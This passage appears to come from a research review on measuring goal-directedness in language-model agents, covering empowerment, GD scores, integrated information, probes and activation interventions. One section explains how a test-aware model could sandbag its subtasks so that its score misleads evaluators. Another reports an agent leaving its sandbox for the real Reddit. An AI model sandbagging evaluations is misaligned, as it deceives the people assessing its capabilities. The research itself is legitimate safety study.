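Empowerment rose with performance across different models and settings in these games. On a smaller grid, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting. Like the login experiment, this shows that the score depends on the model's instructions and memory as well as its weights.

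### How well it tracked success

Song and colleagues then applied the method to WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on three of the four sites, and no relationship on the fourth, a shopping site. The reward counts a success for less if it took more steps. The match with plain success is weaker, as the figures for three of the four models show:

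| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.51 bits | 12%, 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.71 bits | 17%, 0.39 bits |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 bits | 15%, 0.46 bits | 17%, 0.36 bits |
| Shopping | 16%, 0.50 bits | 13%, 0.69 bits | 15%, 0.55 bits |

Empowerment did not rank these three models in the same order as their success rates on any of the sites, and on the shopping site it reversed the order. Many of the differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. But on Reddit, o3 succeeded more than three times as often as GPT-4o-mini, even though its empowerment was slightly lower. Across all four models and sites, the correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages a model visited, did worse, with correlations of at most 0.16.

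The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site for outside addresses, often the real Reddit, so its actions led to many different pages unrelated to the task.

The method had mixed results in τ-bench, where agents use software tools to serve customers. On airline tasks, larger versions of Qwen2.5 had higher empowerment and higher reward. On retail tasks, where all versions passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models made up invalid commands, and the method counted the resulting variety of error messages as control.

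The login experiment gave more promising results. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.15 bits for entering a valid password and −0.11 bits for entering an invalid one. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate, but the gap makes sense because logging in gives an agent access to many more pages. Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains more control than intended, without listing every way it could do so. This seems a better use than ranking models, because a sudden rise in options may deserve attention whatever the agent's goal.

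### Rival goals and recognised tests

Everitt and colleagues measure only a model's pursuit of the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained the model to give short answers or finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing those aims effectively. Adding a command that returns the average of a hundred readings in one step would test this. If the model used the command, brevity would be a good explanation for its stopping early. If it still took readings one at a time, poor planning would be the more likely cause.

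A perfect score is also ambiguous, because building the best tower fits both the goal of building a tall tower and the goal of doing well whenever somebody is checking. These goals would lead to different behaviour only when the model believes that nobody is checking, and obvious test puzzles with wooden blocks are unlikely to create that belief. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and should be read alongside the card's findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

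A model that recognises it is being tested could distort its GD in either direction. If it held back only on the full task, it would get a low score, and *GDM paper* suggests treating an unexpectedly low score as a warning sign of deliberate underperformance. But if it held back on the subtasks, it would lower its predicted score. Suppose it could build towers of 17.4 cm but measures carelessly in every test, so that its predicted and actual heights are both 16.6 cm. Its GD would be 1, and it would look like a less capable model trying its hardest.

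The Avida organisms that "played dead" reached a similar result without recognising that they were being tested. Testing organisms only after they have finished evolving avoids that problem, but testing a language model only after training is not enough, because the model may have read about such tests during training.

None of these three studies first tested its measure on evolved agents with known histories. Song et al. checked their estimate against direct counts and showed that it approximates the intended quantity in simple games, but their players were language models. MacDermott et al. came closer by using policies with known rewards, but they computed those policies instead of evolving them. Everitt et al. compared GD only with other measures of the same language models.

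The step-counting organism in Avida would be a good test case for GD. It can follow an unfamiliar stretch of path, but it turns back too early on the lengthened right-turn path. Its code shows that it was simply counting steps, but GD would probably fall below 1, which would suggest that it was not making full use of its ability to follow a path.

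## Looking for goals inside trained neural networks

Grabowski and colleagues learned that their Avida organism was counting steps by reading through a loop of 16 instructions in its code. Nobody can read a large trained network that way, so researchers need a way to summarise what happens inside it. Two measures from the work on animats, integrated information (Φ) and representation (R), are obvious candidates. Both worked on very small networks but are difficult to apply to a language model.

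### Integrated information

Calculating Φ requires finding the cut that damages a network least. Even if we count only cuts into two parts, a network of N elements has 2^(N−1) − 1 possible cuts, which is 127 for eight elements and 524,287 for 20. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, uses 2,880 numbers at each layer to represent each token (a word or part of a word). If each number counts as an element, the number of possible cuts for one token at one layer has 867 digits.

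Some measures allow a faster search. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, searched a layer of 20 nodes for the ones that carry information from input to output. Testing every set of nodes took about 24 hours, while repeatedly removing the least useful node took about 30 seconds. The shortcut works because a set of nodes never carries more of this information than a larger set that contains it. Φ lacks this property. Two elements that copy each other's last state have a Φ above zero, but adding an unconnected third element reduces Φ for the whole set to zero, because cutting that element off loses no information.

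Another option is to estimate Φ from a system's recorded activity. *Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) adopts an estimate by Mediano and colleagues, which takes the information that the whole system carries from one moment to a later one and subtracts what each part carries by itself:

Φ estimate = I(whole before; whole after) − Σ I(part before; part after)

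This estimate takes much less computation for any given cut, but it can differ from exact Φ even in the simplest cases. Suppose element A is a fresh coin flip at every step and B copies A's last state. The system carries 1 bit forward and neither element alone carries any, so the estimate is 1 bit. Exact Φ is zero because no signal runs from B to A.

The disagreement matters for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In a single pass, signals run only forward, from the input text through the layers to the next token, so exact Φ is zero. To write more than one token, a program adds the new token to the text and runs the network again. Researchers have not settled whether this loop changes the result. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls it a very shallow form of iteration, since nothing persists between passes except the text. The loop also carries little information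 per pass, since a model that chooses among 200,000 tokens can feed back at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits.

In contrast, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the loop lets a language model carry out any computation, with the growing text as its memory. But universality doesn't determine Φ, which measures how a system's parts constrain one another. The unfolding argument relies on the fact that systems able to compute the same things can differ in Φ. If the text counts as part of the system, Φ could be above zero, though probably low, since a cut through the loop severs only one token per pass. Neither a zero nor a positive Φ would show what the model was pursuing, if anything.

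### From representation to relays

Marstaller and colleagues argued that R also works for networks whose elements take continuous values, and so should suit more complex systems. Applying it to a transformer is difficult because it requires deciding what counts as a sensor. In a single pass, the input text determines all of the transformer's internal states. If the whole text counts as the sensors, those states add no information about the world beyond the text, so R is zero regardless of what the model has computed. R can be above zero only if the sensors are defined more narrowly, for example as the latest message, with the earlier conversation counted as memory.

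*The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, examines where a network keeps its information. The team evolved Markov Brains, plain recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a mechanism for keeping or clearing their memory) on the block-catching task, then calculated R for each pairing of a hidden node and a fact about the block. Markov Brains tended to store information about a fact in a few nodes, while the other two kinds of network "smeared" it across many.

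A node's smearing score is the sum of the overlaps between each pair of facts, where the overlap is the smaller of the two amounts of information the node holds about them. If a node holds 0.2 bits about a block's direction, 0.5 about its location and 0.3 about its size, the overlaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is 0.7. A node that holds information about only one fact scores 0.

Those networks had all evolved. Hintze and Adami turned to networks that learn by gradient descent, and measured relay information, the information that passes from input to output through a chosen set of nodes and not through the rest:

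relay information = I(input; output; chosen nodes | other nodes)

Hintze and Adami trained their main network, which had 20 hidden nodes, to recognise handwritten digits. As a control, they joined ten small networks, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognise a single digit, so that they knew which nodes handled which digit. The method identified the right pairs of nodes in the control. In the main network, information about each digit was spread over many nodes, often redundantly. When they disabled sets of nodes, relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in the damage in the control and at least 45% in the main network.

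Unlike R, relay information excludes any information that never reaches the output. It does not measure goals, though, since a digit classifier has no outcome to pursue.

Hintze and Adami estimate that their method could analyse 1,000 nodes in 24 hours. By the same scaling, 2,880 nodes would take about a week, which is feasible, but the amount of data may be a bigger obstacle. The method treats each node as on or off, so 20 nodes have over a million possible patterns, and the researchers had only 60,000 images. With thousands of nodes, nearly every image might produce a unique pattern. The pattern would then seem to identify the digit perfectly, whether or not the network could use it.

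*Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) extended the method to trained networks with a memory. In one task, a network with 12 recurrent nodes receives input about a moving block. The input then goes blank for a few steps, after which the network must output the block's size, direction and brightness. Any information it holds about the block during the blank period is the kind R was meant to capture. Disabling the nodes that relayed one of these properties reduced accuracy on that property more than on the others, so the networks were using the information as well as storing it.

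In LSTMs and a similar design called the GRU, the information settled into particular nodes within about three steps. In plain recurrent networks trained with a fixed delay, it kept moving from node to node, but it moved much less if the delay varied during training. A probe trained on a fixed-delay network's state at one step could therefore fail at the next, even though the network still held the information.

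### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined a behavioural test with a search of the model's internal activity. GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, and was shown the whole grid as text before each move. The researchers made 300 grids, 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from open floors to mazes. They ran the model ten times on each and checked whether each move was on a shortest path.

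They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, which is reasonable evidence of equifinality. The changes do not test persistence, because none of them disturbs the model partway through a run.

Other grids contained a key as well as a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In a third set, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal 71% of the time, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key.

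Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of its training, for example on text about games. The association may also come from the instructions, which stress that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Rerunning the test with instructions that call the key a decoration would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the probes read

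R would be zero here because the whole grid was visible, but a probe can still extract information from the model's activity. Arghal and colleagues recorded activity at three layers, just before and just after the model's written reasoning. They trained a probe to predict from this activity and a square's coordinates whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and up to 76% on grids 11 squares wide, where a linear probe was right only 39% of the time. The more accurate probe recovered a blurred map, labelling several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent. Its best guess at either position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but it located walls poorly.

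Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to read the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time using activity from before the written reasoning, and 66% using activity from afterwards. Longer plans were harder to recover. Using activity from before the reasoning, the best decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7% of cases. The paper compares this with a chance level of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. That baseline is too low, because routes often run straight for several squares, so a decoder that guessed one direction and repeated it would exceed it.

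To compare behaviour with internal evidence, they worked out the best moves on the decoded map and checked whether the model had made them.

| Grids | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 squares wide | 97% | 90% | 48% |
| 11 squares wide | 84% | 77% | 74% |
| 15 squares wide | 79% | 79% | 60% |
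| Few walls | 95% | 89% | 88% |
| Mazes | 67% | 66% | 37% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues also separated goals from abilities, but they used only behaviour to do so.

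The conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The decoded map predicts the model's moves slightly worse than the real grid does (83% against 87% on average), but it should predict them better if the model were acting on it. Moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid (87% of them on the smallest grids and 61% on the largest), most likely because the probe decoded the model's state incorrectly. Some of the model's mistakes would also look right on a wrong map by chance, since on open floor two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal.

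Arghal and colleagues point out that using only the single most probable position for the agent and the goal discards the uncertainty in the decoded map. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But extra candidates also make more moves count as correct, so the score would rise even if the model ignored the map. A fair comparison would give the real grid the same number of candidates by adding random squares close to the true positions.

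### Detecting goal-directedness itself

An earlier project aimed to detect goal-directedness in general, not knowledge of one environment. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a goal-directed policy is one that would be nearly optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which reward only a few states or transitions. They generate half of a set of policies by choosing actions at random and the other half by solving for random rewards, and then train a classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a policy a probability p of coming from the second group, the score is

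G = p / (1 − p)

so a policy with p = 0.8 is four times as likely to have come from optimising a reward as from random choice.

In artificial worlds with ten states, the most useful clue to a policy's goal-directedness was how often it chose to stay in place. Policies that rarely did so and could reach many states scored higher. This fits the idea that optimal policies keep their options open, but a policy that wandered in circles would also rarely stay in place.

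For language models, Xu and Rivera used sparse training in place of sparse rewards. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring some copies on every token of the solution and others on a single token. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of copies by their internal activity. On models trained with a different set of problems, it still ranked one-token training as the sparsest, followed by ten-token and then full training.

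This is weak evidence that the classifier detects goals. All the copies learned to predict the next token, and Xu and Rivera did not show that the sparsely trained ones pursued outcomes more consistently. A copy that learns from one token per problem also receives far less training signal, so the classifier may be detecting how much training changed the model. If so, the ten-token copies would still fall in the middle.

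### Two tasks that looked the same

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this kind of search can work, and tested it in a much simpler setting. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks that were easy enough for every network to learn. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of classifier performed at chance.

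Hintze and Adami conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. They are right about the weights. If a signal passes through two connections in a row with weights 2 and 3, the output is six times the input, and weights of 1 and 6 or −2 and −3 give the same result. The order of nodes within a layer is also arbitrary, as they note, so 20 hidden nodes can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways without changing what the network does. Networks trained separately will generally end up with different arrangements.

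This explains why raw weights are hard to compare across networks, but the weights may still contain the information. Multiplying a linear network's layers together gives one set of weights that describes everything the network does. A classifier given those combined weights could probably tell the two tasks apart, unless both needed the same dividing line. Comparing all the networks' outputs on the same inputs should also work.

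The experiment has even less bearing on probes like those in the grid world study. Each of those probes reads the activity of a single network, whose arrangement stays fixed, so it has to learn only one arrangement. Researchers may need a new probe for each model because arrangements vary between networks, but this does not prevent them from reading a goal in any particular model. The experiment's two tasks were also not goals in the usual sense, because a classifier labels its input rather than bringing about a later outcome.

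### Changing what a network represents

A probe that can read the position of the cheese from a network's activity doesn't show that the network is seeking the cheese, because a probe could also learn to read that position from a photograph of the maze. As with R, only changing the relevant activity can show whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

In the classic example, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. As with the step-counter in Avida, its behaviour during training fitted both goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that three distances in a maze predicted with 82% accuracy whether the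 network would reach the cheese, against 71% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for the length of the path.

About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity marked the cheese's position. They then intervened in three ways:

- **Swapping activity between mazes:** they replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from another maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner part changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%.
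- **Editing a single number:** they set one of the 32,768 activity values at that layer to a high value. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.
- **Adding or subtracting a difference:** they recorded activity with and without cheese and subtracted the difference, which made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect.

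The first result shows that the channels influence behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position. The 40% figure is hard to judge by itself, since moving the real cheese would not change the best move in every maze either. The single-number edit could not send the network to every square, and even editing all 11 channels worked less well than moving the real cheese. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find.

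This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, but most of the edits seem to change where the network detects cheese, not how much it is drawn to cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the difference often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting cheese at that spot. In the test on rats, by contrast, the experimenter leaves the lever visible and spoils the reward. The equivalent here would be an edit that stopped the network from heading for the cheese, even though the cheese's position could still be read from the 11 channels.

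Later work has looked for plans as well as locations. Arghal et al. cite 2025 studies by Lindsey et al. and others in which language models chose later words before writing the words that led up to them. They also cite signs of planning in other kinds of network, including one that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Their own interventions were less encouraging than those on the maze network. They took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves, and copied GPT-OSS-20B's activity from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at a layer where the probes could read the goal's position, but copying every layer at once did. When both grids called for the same move, copying left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure was not simply disrupting the model.

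Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the information over many layers. Alternatively, the model may have copied the goal's position to other tokens before the edited layer, so the edit doesn't change those copies. The result for all layers gives little evidence about which activity represents the goal. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is close to showing it the other grid, and replacing everything at the last token before its answer is close to copying the other answer.
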